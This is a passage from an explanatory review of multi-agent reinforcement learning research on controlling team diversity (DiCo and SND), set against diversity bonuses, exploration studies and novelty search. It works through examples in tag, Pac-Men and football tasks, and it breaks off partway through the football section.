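In a preliminary test on the two-goal task, with three seeds, the reward again rose with the target, and the agents again differed most in the area between the goals. The SND measured in rollouts also rose with the target but did not match it, because the robots do not visit all parts of the observation space equally often.

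Bettini and colleagues think this version could be useful when agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data and must later cope with situations outside it. But a team can use up some of its diversity in situations that never arise. Standard DiCo avoids this by measuring diversity only in situations the agents encounter.

### Computing cost

Once trained, a DiCo team needs no more computation to run than an unconstrained team with the same networks. For $n$ agents, each step takes one pass through the shared network and one through each agent's own network, or $n+1$ in total. Physically separate robots can run their share of these passes in parallel.

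During training, measuring the deviations takes another $n$ passes, for a total of $2n+1$, and $n(n-1)/2$ distance calculations. A team of five needs 11 passes and 10 distances, and a team of 50 needs 101 passes and 1,225 distances. The passes usually take most of the time, according to Bettini and colleagues, and their number grows only linearly with team size. In very large teams, the distance calculations also take significant time, as Ray's timings showed.

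### Why exact control needs continuous actions

DiCo's proof covers continuous actions, such as forces. When agents choose from a list of actions instead, the network typically outputs a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scaling the scores does not scale the differences between probabilities by the same factor.

Suppose two football players choose between passing and shooting. The shared network scores both actions equally, but one player's deviation raises the score for passing by 2 and the other's lowers it by 2. The players then pass with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, a difference of 0.76. Halving the deviations changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, a difference of 0.46 rather than the 0.38 that exact control would require.

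The shared part also no longer cancels out. If it raises the score for passing by 3 for both players, the original deviations give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.73, which differ by only 0.26. The measure therefore meets neither part of DiCo's general condition.

Bettini and colleagues write that a continuous measure cannot quantify the diversity of discrete actions. Büchi and colleagues disagree, writing that distances between policies remain well defined for such actions, but that the rescaling would meet its target only approximately. The example supports this second view, since the difference between the players' probabilities is easy to measure but hard to set. Rescaling the probabilities directly would restore the proportionality, but a large factor could push them below 0 or above 1.

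### Rewarding diversity instead

Earlier methods encouraged diversity by adding something to the training objective. Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier to guess from an observation which agent it came from. Agent $i$'s reward becomes

$$r+\alpha\,p(i\mid o_i)$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, $p(i\mid o_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct agent, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the researcher chooses. With two agents that the classifier cannot tell apart, this probability is 0.5 for both. If one of them happens to visit the left-hand room more often, its probability there rises above 0.5. The larger bonus draws it back to that room, which makes it even easier to identify.

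This feedback depends on some initial difference between the agents, so Jiang and Lu add two terms to the classifier's training to help it distinguish them sooner. Without these terms, the bonus brought only a modest improvement in a maze where four agents collect dots from four rooms.

The bonus depends on where the agents go, so agents that follow the same rule from different starting points could earn a high bonus even though their SND is zero.

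Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their bonus, $r^I$, is high when an agent's identity can be inferred from its trajectory, through either its actions or the observations that follow. They add $\beta r^I$ to the task reward, where $\beta$ is again a weight.

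Each of their agents chooses actions using a Q-function rather than a separate policy network. The Q-function estimates the return from every available action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Each agent's function is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, as in DiCo three years later. A penalty on the size of the individual part encourages agents to rely on the shared one, but it does not determine how different they become. In a similar maze, the individual parts had most influence in the central room and the corridors, where the agents had to separate, while the shared part had more influence in the outer rooms, where they all searched for dots.

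In Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), *ROMA*, differences belong to roles, which can change while the agents act. One network turns an agent's current observation into a role, represented by a list of numbers, and another turns the role into the parameters of the agent's Q-function. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{TD}+\lambda_I\mathcal{L}_I+\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D$$

The first term is the ordinary error in predicting returns. The second makes it possible to infer an agent's role from its past behaviour, and the third encourages any two agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently. In a battle from the strategy game StarCraft II, roles at first depended on the agents' positions. A few steps later they depended on remaining health, and the team protected injured agents. In DiCo, by contrast, each deviation belongs to the same agent throughout.

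*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) trains a team to vary its strategy from one attempt at a task to the next. At the start of each attempt, a high-level policy draws a random variable that all the agents receive. The training objective rewards mutual information between this variable and the team's joint trajectory, so different values come to produce different strategies. The agents follow one strategy for the whole attempt, whereas in ordinary random exploration each agent tries random actions independently.

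This helped in a ten-step game. In median results over 20 runs, MAVEN found the best possible strategy, worth 13, while a standard method called QMIX settled on one worth 10. These results show the value of coordinated exploration, but not of differences between team-mates, which MAVEN does not directly reward.

### How a bonus can change the best policy

Adding a diversity bonus can make a worse solution to the task score higher. For example, a team might earn 10 from the task by acting alike, with a bonus of 0.2, or 9 by acting differently, with a bonus of 0.9. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the totals are 10.2 and 9.9, so acting alike is still best. If the weight is 2, they are 10.4 and 10.8, so training favours acting differently even though it earns less from the task.

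The preference changes at a weight of about 1.43. If all the task rewards were twice as large, it would change at 2.86, so a weight that suits one task may need retuning for another. Bettini and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this.

DiCo can also miss the best solution, because the target diversity may rule it out. However, the reward function is the same at every diversity level, so a researcher can compare returns directly to see how much each level lowers them.

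A more recent method tries to correct the bonus during training. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, train a module that ranks the agents at each step and gives them different bonuses according to rank. The agents learn from both these bonuses and the task reward. The algorithm then adjusts the module to increase the task reward that the updated agents receive.

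Mai and colleagues tested this in a maze where one of four rooms held the most dots and the agents had only 17 steps. One agent could not clear that room in time, so the best plan was for two agents to go there and leave another room empty. Agents trained with Jiang and Lu's bonus spread out over all four rooms, while two of the agents with ranked bonuses went to the fullest room. This is consistent with the concern that a bonus for being identifiable can spread agents out too much. Mai and colleagues attribute the result to the other methods getting stuck in local optima, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

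They also say their method keeps training in line with the original objective. This is a weaker assurance than leaving the reward unchanged, because the agents still learn from the mixture and the module must also keep its bonuses close to a preset ranking.

Methods that reward diversity have some advantages over DiCo. They work with discrete actions, including the 19 moves available to players in Google Research Football, a simulator that both Li and colleagues and Mai and colleagues used. They can reward agents for reaching different places as well as for acting differently, and they don't require a target level. Büchi and colleagues consider added rewards and losses easier to build and optimise than constraints, but note that these rewards and losses give only a weak guarantee of how diverse the team will be.

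It is hard to say whether a diversity bonus or a set level of diversity performs better, because neither Mai and colleagues nor Bettini and colleagues tested one against the other on the same task. Mai and colleagues compared their method with other reward-based methods and with ordinary training, on tasks with discrete actions. Bettini and colleagues compared DiCo with shared and unconstrained policies, on tasks with continuous actions.

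### Diversity in populations

Population methods look for different solutions to the same task. Fu and colleagues point out that these solutions can behave very differently even when they earn similar rewards. Bettini and colleagues describe two such methods for several agents. Charakorn and colleagues (2023) train agents to work well with their own partners but badly with anyone else's, which produces distinct ways of cooperating, though only in two-player games. Ingvarsson and colleagues (2023) use an evolutionary algorithm to build a collection of teams that perform well in different ways. Other population methods add a term to the training objective that measures how much solutions differ, so they face the same problem of weighting diversity against reward.

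## Does a set level of diversity help a team explore?

Bettini and colleagues report four experiments in which a team held at a suitable level of diversity learned faster, earned more reward, or both, than teams that shared one policy. In at least three, it also did better than an unconstrained team. But all four tasks still reward agents for acting differently from one another after training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from exploration.

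### Random noise and lasting differences

Suppose four robots stand at a crossroads with food at the end of each road, too far away to see. If they share a policy, they have the same observation and the same action distribution, so anything new they try has to come from randomness in their actions.

How far this randomness takes the robots depends on how long each random choice lasts. After 100 steps, a robot that picks a new direction at every step is typically only about 10 steps from where it started, because many of its moves cancel out, while a robot that keeps to one random direction is 100 steps away. If a road is three times as long, the robot with a fixed direction needs three times as many steps to reach the end, but the other robot needs roughly nine times as many. Most algorithms add the noise to an action that the policy already prefers, so the robots all go down the same road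 and deviate only slightly from the same path.

A difference between policies lasts much longer, because a robot's own deviation pushes it the same way each time it receives the same observation. If each of the four robots picked a road at random and kept to it, the team would visit 2.7 of the four roads on average, instead of one.

A minimum level of diversity can rule out the less useful combinations. If every robot pushes with a strength of 1 along one of the roads, a team that uses all four roads has an SND of 1.61, while a team that leaves a road unused has an SND of at most 1.37. A minimum SND of 1.5 would therefore exclude every team that leaves a road unused.

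Learning from noise is also harder with a shared policy. If noise carries one robot down the left-hand road to food, the update makes every robot more likely to turn left. The next time, the group goes left together and leaves the other roads unexplored. A robot with a deviation of its own can learn to go left while the others keep going elsewhere. Bettini and colleagues saw this problem in two tasks, where noise slightly separated the agents with a shared policy but did not help them learn different behaviour.

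De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, give a formula for how much differences between agents add to the team's coverage. Let $d_i$ be the distribution of the places that agent $i$ visits, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these distributions over all $m$ agents. Then

$$H(\bar d)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(d_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_i\,\|\,\bar d)$$

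The entropy $H$ is higher when visits are spread evenly over more places. The first term on the right is the average coverage of the individual agents. The second term uses the KL divergence to measure how much each agent's visits differ from the whole team's.

For example, suppose four agents each divide their time equally between 10 places. If they all visit the same 10, the entropy of the team's data is $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits. If they visit 40 different places between them, it is $\log_2 40=5.32$ bits. Each agent visits 10 places in both cases, so the extra 2 bits come entirely from the second term.

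A high SND doesn't guarantee a large second term, because SND compares the agents' actions, while this formula compares the places they visit. Two robots that circle the same block in opposite directions act differently at every point but visit the same places.

### Sampling, Dispersion and Pac-Men

The table lists the designs of the four experiments. IDDPG and MADDPG learn deterministic policies and add noise to the actions during training. The critic in MADDPG uses information from all the agents, while each critic in IDDPG uses only one agent's. MAPPO is a version of IPPO in which the critic receives information from all the agents.

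| Task | Agents | Algorithm | Seeds | Main SND targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3 | IDDPG | 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Dispersion | 4 | MADDPG | 4 | 0 and 6 |
| Pac-Men | 4 | IPPO | 6 | 0 and a series of minimum levels |
| Differential Steering | 4 | MAPPO | 3 | 0, 0.5, 1.33 and 2 |

In Sampling, three agents start together in the centre of an area divided into cells. The team earns a reward when an agent enters a cell that no agent has visited. Each agent observes its own position and the remaining rewards in the three-by-three block of cells around it.

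Agents with a shared policy stayed in a group and earned the least reward. Unconstrained agents set off in different directions but later converged on the same part of the area, where they revisited each other's cells. The team with a diversity target of 5 earned the most reward. Each of its agents kept to its own region, zigzagging outwards along a diagonal and coming back without crossing another agent's path.

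The two teams that spread out made similar first moves. The unconstrained agents' directions were 90°, 90° and 180° apart, and the constrained agents' were each roughly 120° apart. For forces with a strength of 1, these arrangements have SNDs of 1.61 and 1.73, respectively. The teams differed more later, when only the unconstrained agents drifted back together.

In Dispersion, four agents start in the centre with four items of food at random positions around them. The team earns 1 for each item eaten. Agents with a shared policy went from item to item as a group. Unconstrained agents learned to split up, but still did so imperfectly at the end of training. In one recorded run, two took the two items at the top while the other two went for the same item at the bottom right. With a diversity target of 6, each agent went straight to a different item, and the team learned to do this sooner.

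Every agent in Dispersion can see all the food, so the team only has to find a good way to divide it. If each agent chose an item at random, all four would choose different ones only 9% of the time (24 of the 256 possible combinations). If the agents have to differ, good divisions should turn up more often in the training data.

Pac-Men requires more searching. Bettini and colleagues adapted it from the maze where Li and colleagues tested their diversity bonus. Four agents start at the crossing of four corridors, which have lengths in the ratio 1:2:3:2 and food at the far ends. The agents have 300 steps. They do not know their own position and observe only whether there is food in the three-by-three block of cells around them. All four therefore see the same empty block for most of the run, so a shared policy cannot send them down different corridors.

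For this task, Bettini and colleagues set only a minimum SND and let the agents become more diverse if that helped. Teams with higher minimums earned more reward, and those with a minimum of 2 or above also learned much faster from the start of training. Only teams held at high diversity found all the food, including the item at the end of the longest corridor.

It isn't surprising that these teams beat one that cannot divide up at all, so Bettini and colleagues also trained a shared policy that received a label identifying the agent. With the label, one network can learn to send each agent down its own corridor. This helped, but the labelled team still learned more slowly and earned less reward than teams held at high diversity, so being able to act differently was not enough to make the agents do so quickly.

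Another possible reason for the labelled team's result is that its network had to produce very different actions from observations that were identical except for the label, which may be hard to learn. Bettini and colleagues suggest this explanation for a labelled team in the steering task. The comparison between minimum levels is better evidence, because those teams had the same kinds of network and differed only in the minimum.

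### Starting the search at a calculated level

The fourth experiment, in the journal version of *System Neural Diversity*, uses the rowboat with two agents on each side. The agents have to turn the boat to a given heading, and a new heading appears each time they succeed. They observe the boat's orientation but not which side they are on.

Before training, Bettini and colleagues calculated that the best diversity level was 1.33, the SND of a team whose two sides push in opposite directions at full strength.

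The team held at an SND of 1.33 earned the most reward. The unconstrained team reached similar behaviour and a similar SND, but took longer. Targets of 0.5 and 2 lowered the reward. A labelled team with a shared policy settled on a worse solution. Bettini and colleagues conclude that controlling diversity gives exploration a head start.

However, a target of 1.33 already specifies much of the solution. If the agents' actions are deterministic and within the limits, 1.33 is the highest SND that four of them can have. To reach it, two agents must push forwards and two backwards, all at full strength, in every situation. There are only three ways to divide four agents into two pairs, and in one of them the two members of each pair are on the same side of the boat. The agents only have to find that pairing and learn which pair should push forwards in each situation. Because this search is so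 small, they could succeed sooner even if they explored no better than before.

By the same calculation, no set of deterministic actions within the limits can reach the target SND of 2. The team could reach it only if the policies' outputs went outside the permitted range or the agents differed in how random their actions were. The poor result for this target shows the harm done by an impossible target, which may differ from the harm done by too much diversity.

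### Whether targets of 5 and 6 are possible

A similar question applies to the targets in Sampling and Dispersion. Bettini and colleagues explain how to find the highest possible SND for deterministic policies whose actions have limits, by placing the agents' actions as far apart as those limits allow. They do not state the limits for these two tasks.

If each of the two components of a force can range from −1 to 1, the permitted forces form a square with sides of length 2. The average distance is greatest when every agent's force is at a different corner. With four agents, four pairs of forces are then 2 apart and two pairs are 2.83 apart, so SND is 2.28, which is also the maximum for three agents. The targets of 5 and 6 are more than twice this maximum.

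These targets could be met only if the limits were at least ±2.2 in Sampling and ±2.64 in Dispersion. Even then, the agents would have to push towards different corners in every situation, including situations where two of them should go the same way.

If the limits were ±1, the teams could have met their targets only before the simulator clipped the forces, which is when DiCo measures diversity. The measured SND could have been 6 while the SND of the applied forces was at most 2.28. The penalty for going outside the permitted range could also never have fallen to zero. In effect, the target would have pushed the agents strongly towards the greatest possible difference.

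This would not undo the main result, since the agents go to different places in the recorded runs. But it would mean that other researchers cannot use the figures of 5 and 6 to judge how much diversity such tasks need.

The minimum SND of 2 in Pac-Men is also higher than the 1.61 that four agents would have if each pushed straight along a different corridor with a strength of 1. To reach 2, they would need to push harder or diagonally, or to differ in how random their actions are, since that difference also counts towards SND for the policies in this task.

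### Better data or a better final policy?

"Exploration" has two meanings in these experiments. In reinforcement learning, it usually means gathering information to improve the policy later. In Sampling, it means covering the area, which is the task itself, so a team should still spread out after it has finished learning. In Pac-Men too, the agents take different corridors under the best final policy.

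When a task requires agents to spread out, a high diversity target could help in two ways. The agents may gather more varied data and so learn faster. The target also excludes policies that keep the agents together, which do badly on these tasks, so the team could earn a higher reward even if its data were no better. A higher reward therefore doesn't by itself show that the team explored better. The same problem affects the experiments with tag and football, where good play also requires different roles.

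The fast early learning in Pac-Men fits the exploration argument but doesn't prove it, because a team whose agents must go in different directions finds more food from the start, before it has learned anything from that food.

To separate the two effects, one could hold a team at high diversity early in training and then remove the constraint. If the team kept its advantage over one that was never constrained, better exploration would be a more likely explanation. DiCo would make this easy because the target can change during training. None of the four experiments did this, and there appears to be no published test of this kind on a team held at a set SND.

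A task in which agents should search separately but then act alike would also help test this. For example, robots might have to find a hidden exit and then all leave through it. High diversity could help them find the exit, but a diversity target that stayed high could prevent them from leaving together. Testing a permanent target on this task would show the drawbacks of diversity as well as any benefit to exploration.

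Another option is to train a new learner with no diversity constraint on data gathered by a diverse team. Any advantage would then have to come from the data.

### Agents that explore separate copies of an environment

De Paola and colleagues ran a test of this last kind, but without DiCo. Each agent explores its own copy of the same environment, rather than working as part of a team in a shared one, and there is no task reward. The algorithm adjusts every agent's policy to increase the entropy of the places they collectively visit, which encourages each agent to go where the others do not.

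The experiments used two small grids, one with two rooms joined by a corridor and the other a maze. Each grid had a version in which actions always worked as intended and one in which they sometimes went wrong. The experiments compared groups of two, four or six specialised agents with a single policy that made the same number of runs. Over five seeds, the specialised agents visited more distinct places and collected data with higher entropy. The benefit of each additional agent shrank as the groups grew, probably because the grids were so small that the agents' paths began to overlap.

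The two-room grid shows why a single policy can explore less than specialised policies, even if it acts at random. Agents start in the middle of the corridor and have eight steps, enough to reach a far corner of one room but not to explore both. If a single policy chooses a room at random on each run, two runs end up in the same room half the time, whereas two specialised agents can choose different rooms every time.

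De Paola and colleagues then trained a new agent using only the recorded data. They placed a reward at one location, trained the agent to reach it, and repeated this for every possible location. The agent reached far more locations when trained on data from the specialised agents than on data from the single policy or from random actions. The new agent had only one policy, so the advantage must have come from the data.

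This is good evidence that agents with different policies can gather more useful data. It is weaker evidence that setting a team's SND has the same effect, because these agents learned specifically to visit different places, whereas a DiCo team learns from the task reward and only has to differ in its actions.

Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, apply the same idea to agents that share one environment. They consider three goals for such agents. The first is to cover every combination of positions that the agents can be in together. The second is for each agent to cover the environment on its own, ignoring the rest. The third is to spread the agents' pooled visits as evenly as possible across the environment.

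Suppose two robots each spend a whole run in one of two rooms. If each robot chooses its room at random, all four combinations of positions are equally likely, which is ideal for the first aim, but both robots are in the same room in half the runs. If one robot always takes the left room and the other always takes the right, they produce only one combination. Neither robot covers both rooms on its own, but together they do so in every run. Over very many runs, the pooled visits are spread evenly between the rooms in both cases, so the advantage of fixed roles appears only when there are few runs.

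Zamboni and colleagues report that this pooled objective also gave agents better initial policies for later tasks with rare rewards. Their method is closer to team learning than the work with separate copies, but it still changes the agents' objective during exploration and does not hold them at a chosen level of diversity.

In *K-Myriad*, De Paola, Mutti and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing what happens when diversity is present early and then removed. They trained 1, 10 or 50 policies to explore, using 1,000 simulated four-legged robots. The policies shared most of one network but had separate final layers. As before, each robot had its own copy of the environment and received no task reward.

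More policies improved coverage only on some terrain. On open ground, a single policy achieved the highest entropy, ten came close, and 50 learned more slowly. The total amount of data was fixed, so each of the 50 policies learned from only about 20 robots' runs at a time. On more difficult terrain, with stairs or uneven caves, the group of 50 achieved higher entropy with less data. Diversity therefore helps exploration only when the wider coverage makes up for the smaller amount of data each policy receives.

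De Paola and colleagues then gave a robot a goal to reach and rewarded it only for getting close. They tested the 50 policies on this task, kept the most successful one and trained it further with ordinary reinforcement learning. It learned faster at first than a policy from the single-explorer group, because it already tended to go near the goal, but the two had similar success rates by the end of training. Both did much better than a policy that started from random parameters and first had to learn to walk.

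Here the diversity gave the later learner a head start but no lasting advantage over a single good explorer. Part of the head start came from choosing among 50 policies, which a cooperating team cannot do if all its agents must keep working together. The result is still a reason to examine a diverse team's learning speed and final performance separately.

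## Can a set level of diversity free a team from a poor local optimum?

A set level of diversity can free a team from a poor local optimum, at least in a simulated game of tag. Two chasers with no set level both ran straight after the evader. When Bettini and colleagues held a pair at about twice the diversity that such chasers reach by themselves, the pair learned to ambush and corner the evader, and the reward almost doubled. Diverse teams also did better in their football experiments, but it is less clear that escaping a local optimum was the reason.

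### A team stuck on chasing

A small invented game shows how a diversity requirement can help. Two agents try to catch an evader, and each can chase, drive or block. They earn 5 if both chase and 10 if one drives the evader towards the other, who blocks its way. Every other combination earns 0.

| | Chase | Drive | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chase** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Drive** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Block** | 0 | 10 | 0 |

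Suppose both agents chase. If only one of them switches to another action, the reward drops to 0. It doesn't help if both change a little, either. Let the agents stop chasing with probabilities $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and assume the best case, in which one then always drives and the other always blocks. The expected reward is

$$5(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)+10\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2=5-5(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)+15\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$$

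When both probabilities are small, their product is much smaller than their sum, so the reward falls. If both are 0.1, the reward is 4.15. If they keep rising together, the reward falls as low as 3.33 and returns to 5 only when each agent chases a third of the time. Both chasing is therefore a local optimum, and training that improves the policies in small steps will stay there.

Now suppose the agents have to choose different actions, so they can't both chase. The team might start with one agent chasing and the other driving, which earns 0. If the chaser begins to block with probability $\varepsilon$, the team earns $10\varepsilon$ on average, so each small increase in $\varepsilon$ raises the reward until it reaches 10. The same is true of the other permitted combinations that earn 0, because changing one agent's action is always enough to reach 10.

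A weaker requirement may not work. Suppose the total variation distance between the two policies has to be at least $\delta$. The smallest departure from both chasing is for one agent to drive with probability $\delta$ while the other always chases, which earns $5(1-\delta)$. If the agent that always chases now starts to block with a small probability $\eta$, the reward changes by

$$\bigl[5(1-\delta)(1-\eta)+10\,\delta\eta\bigr]-5(1-\delta)=\eta\,(15\delta-5)$$

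This is positive only if $\delta$ is greater than 1/3. With a required distance of 0.2, the team would stay stuck and earn 4, less than it would with no requirement. With a required distance of 0.5, it would start at only 2.5 but could then improve step by step.

### A limit that is not a trap

The game that Fu and colleagues analysed, in which two agents earn 1 for choosing differently and 0 otherwise, has no such trap. Suppose the choice is between two goals, and the agents choose goal A with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If $m$ is the average of these probabilities and $c=|p-q|$ is the gap between them, the expected reward is

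$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=2m(1-m)+\frac{c^2}{2}$$

A shared policy has no gap, so it earns at most 0.5. If the agents have to keep a gap of $c$, they can earn up to $0.5+c^2/2$, which they reach when $m$ is 0.5.

If the task is instead to choose the same goal, the best reward with a forced gap is $1-c$. The agents reach this reward when one always goes to goal B and the other goes to goal A with probability $c$.

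| Forced gap | Best reward if the goals must differ | Best reward if the goals must match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small gap hurts a team much more in the matching task than it helps in the other, so it is useful to know which kind of task a team faces before setting its level of diversity.

When the goals must differ, agents with separate policies don't need a forced gap to do well. If both start with a probability of 0.5, neither can raise the reward alone. But if one moves to 0.6 and the other to 0.4, the reward rises to 0.52. The starting point is a saddle point, where the reward rises in some directions and falls in others. Gradient training increases $p$ at a rate of $1-2q$ and $q$ at a rate of $1-2p$, so the gap $c$ grows at a rate of $2c$. Even a tiny initial difference grows faster and faster. Fu and colleagues' proof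 that separate policies can learn this game relies on earlier results showing that noisy gradient training escapes saddle points. Forcing a gap would only let the agents skip the slow start.

The most a shared policy can earn falls steeply as the team grows. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for a game with an even number of agents, $n$, in which the team earns 1 only if the first half of the agents choose one action and the second half choose the other. The best shared policy earns $2/2^n$, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.125 for four and about 0.002 for ten. One reason for the steep fall is that only two arrangements earn the reward. If any even split earned it, four agents with a shared policy could earn 0.375.

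An exact target can also rule out the best policy. Fixing the distance between the policies at exactly $\delta$ in the chasing game would limit the team's reward to $5+5\delta^2$. A distance of 0.5 would rule out both agents chasing, but would also limit the reward to 6.25. This matters less in a task with many different situations, because DiCo fixes only the average distance, so the agents can differ fully where it is most useful.

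### Does a smaller search explain the benefit?

Bettini and colleagues attribute the benefit of DiCo to the smaller set of policies that training has to search.

In the two-goal game, fixing the gap does make the set much smaller, because the possible pairs of $p$ and $q$ form a square and only two lines across it remain. But a neural network has far more than two parameters. If a team's networks have 10,000, fixing one quantity leaves roughly 9,999 independent directions in which the team can change. A minimum level removes no directions, yet the teams in the Pac-Men task had only a minimum and still benefited from it.

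Low targets are an exception because they reduce what the team can do. A target of zero leaves only the shared policy. With a target of 0.1, two agents can be 1 or more apart for at most a tenth of the observations. This reduction may be why two robots with the same goal learned faster at targets of 0 and 0.1 than without a constraint. Targets close to the highest possible SND are also very restrictive, as in the rowboat task.

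Between these extremes, which policies the target excludes matters more than how many. A target can help if it rules out the area around a poor local optimum, even if it leaves almost all other policies available, but it may not help if it leaves that optimum in place, however many directions it removes.

But excluding one poor policy does not guarantee a good one. Two chasers could meet a high diversity target if one ran after the evader and the other drove into a wall. The team still has to learn a better policy from the task reward, as it does in the invented game once the agents can't both chase.

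### Searching for novelty

A similar argument comes from research on evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, select the best and make altered copies of them. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used one to train a robot to navigate a maze. The usual approach would be to select the robots that finish closest to the goal. But the maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot in one of them had to move away from the goal to reach it.

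Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal when selecting robots. It favours a robot that finishes far from where other robots have finished, and calculates this as

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual at the time. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another robot gains nothing by finishing there.

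The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Selecting for novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, compared with 56,000 for the usual approach of selecting for closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. A simulated two-legged robot also walked farther with novelty search, averaging 4.0 metres rather than 2.9.

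Removing the maze's outer walls exposed a weakness in novelty search, because robots could then always finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning to get through the maze. The description of behaviour also matters. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, so that robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Agents in a team can likewise meet a diversity target in ways that don't help with the task, especially if the measure captures the wrong kind of difference.

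DiCo and novelty search both keep training from simply following the reward into a poor local optimum. Novelty search compares current attempts with an archive of past ones, which discourages returning to places already tried. A DiCo team still learns from the task reward, and DiCo compares team-mates with each other. DiCo has no such archive, so a team could leave one poor policy and spend the rest of training on another with the required SND.

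Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems*, apply a related idea to teams of simulated rovers. Their evolutionary algorithm searches for team policies with good trade-offs between two objectives. They add a small bonus to each objective's score for how widely the rovers' joint positions vary during a run. In one task, two rovers start near two sites that earn 1 point per time step when both rovers visit. Two similar sites behind a wall earn 5 points, but the rovers have to give up the easy reward to reach them.

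The bonus raised the average hypervolume, a measure of how good and varied the available trade-offs are, from 822 to 973, or 18%. Each version had about 30 runs, but the standard errors were 165 and 142, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second task, where the rovers had to choose between quick rewards and larger, later ones, the increase was 48%, but each version had only three runs, and Santos and colleagues call the result exploratory. The bonus also rewards a team for moving around rather than for differences between its members, so two rovers that explored side by side could earn it.

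### Tag

The tag experiment in the DiCo paper is the clearest test of whether setting the SND helps a team escape a poor local optimum. Two chasers, an evader and two round obstacles start at random positions. Each agent observes its own position and the others' relative positions, and moves by pushing itself in some direction. For every time step in which a chaser is touching the evader, the chasers share a reward of 1 and the evader loses 1. All the agents learn with IPPO, but the evader stops learning after 3 million frames. Bettini and colleagues ran each version with five seeds.

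| Target SND | Reward | What the chasers did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slightly below the unconstrained team | Both took the shortest path to the evader |
| None (SND settled at about 0.3) | Similar to the shared policy | Both took the shortest path to the evader |
| 0.3 | Same as the unconstrained team | Both chased the evader directly |
| 0.6 | Almost double | Ambushing, cornering and marking |

With both chasers behind it, the evader could circle an obstacle indefinitely. In one recording of the team with a target of 0.6, one chaser stayed close behind the evader while the other took a longer route around the obstacle and cut it off on the far side. If both had followed the evader into the gap, the exit would have been open.

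In another recording, one chaser drew the evader into a corner while its partner approached and blocked the remaining ways out, until the evader could not move. The third strategy resembles man-to-man marking in football. One chaser kept its distance and followed the evader's movements to intercept any attempt to reach the top half of the area. This left the evader less space and let the other chaser touch it more often. The marking chaser's own movements earned no reward directly, so a pair that learns by small improvements might never discover them. Bettini and colleagues don't report how often each strategy occurred.

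The team with a target of 0.3 serves as a control, since it had the same kind of networks and the same rescaling as the team at 0.6. It did no better than the unconstrained team, so the gain must come from the higher level of diversity and not from DiCo's design in itself. The result is also evidence that the gain doesn't come from a smaller search, since fixing SND at 0.3 removes as many directions as fixing it at 0.6. Unlike a target of 0.6, a target of 0.3 still allows both agents to chase. There are no results for targets between these two, so it isn't clear how high the target has to be before the chasers change strategy.

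The unconstrained team could have learned everything the team at 0.6 did, because nothing limited its diversity. Its lower reward therefore shows that training failed to find a better policy that was available. This is consistent with a local optimum but doesn't prove there was one. The team might have been improving too slowly to notice, or might have found an ambush with more training. One could check by making many small changes to the trained policies and seeing whether any raised the reward.

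The diversity target was also 0.6 from the start, so the team never had to abandon an established chasing strategy. A more direct test of escape would let a team learn to chase before raising its target.

The comparison may also be unfair. If each team trained its own evader, as the set-up suggests, teams with different diversity targets faced different evaders. An evader that stopped learning after practising against one kind of chaser may be easier to catch than one that practised against another kind. Testing all the trained teams against the same set of evaders would settle this.

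### Simulated football

Football is a harder test, because a team has to combine individual skills such as dribbling with a plan that may take many seconds to succeed. Bettini and colleagues trained teams of two and five players against opponents that followed a hand-written script. A match ended when either side scored or after 500 time steps (50 seconds of simulated time).

The players learned in two versions of the game. In the non-kicking version, they could only move themselves, so they had to touch the ball to move it. In the kicking version, they could also turn and kick, though only the player closest to the ball could kick it at any moment. The scripted opponents never kicked. All the players could see the ball and every opponent, and they exchanged observations with their team-mates.

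The team received a reward of 100 for scoring a goal and lost 100 for conceding one. It also received 10 times the distance by which the ball moved closer to the opponents' goal, and lost the same amount when the ball moved back. Early in training, there was a small extra reward when the player closest to the ball approached it.

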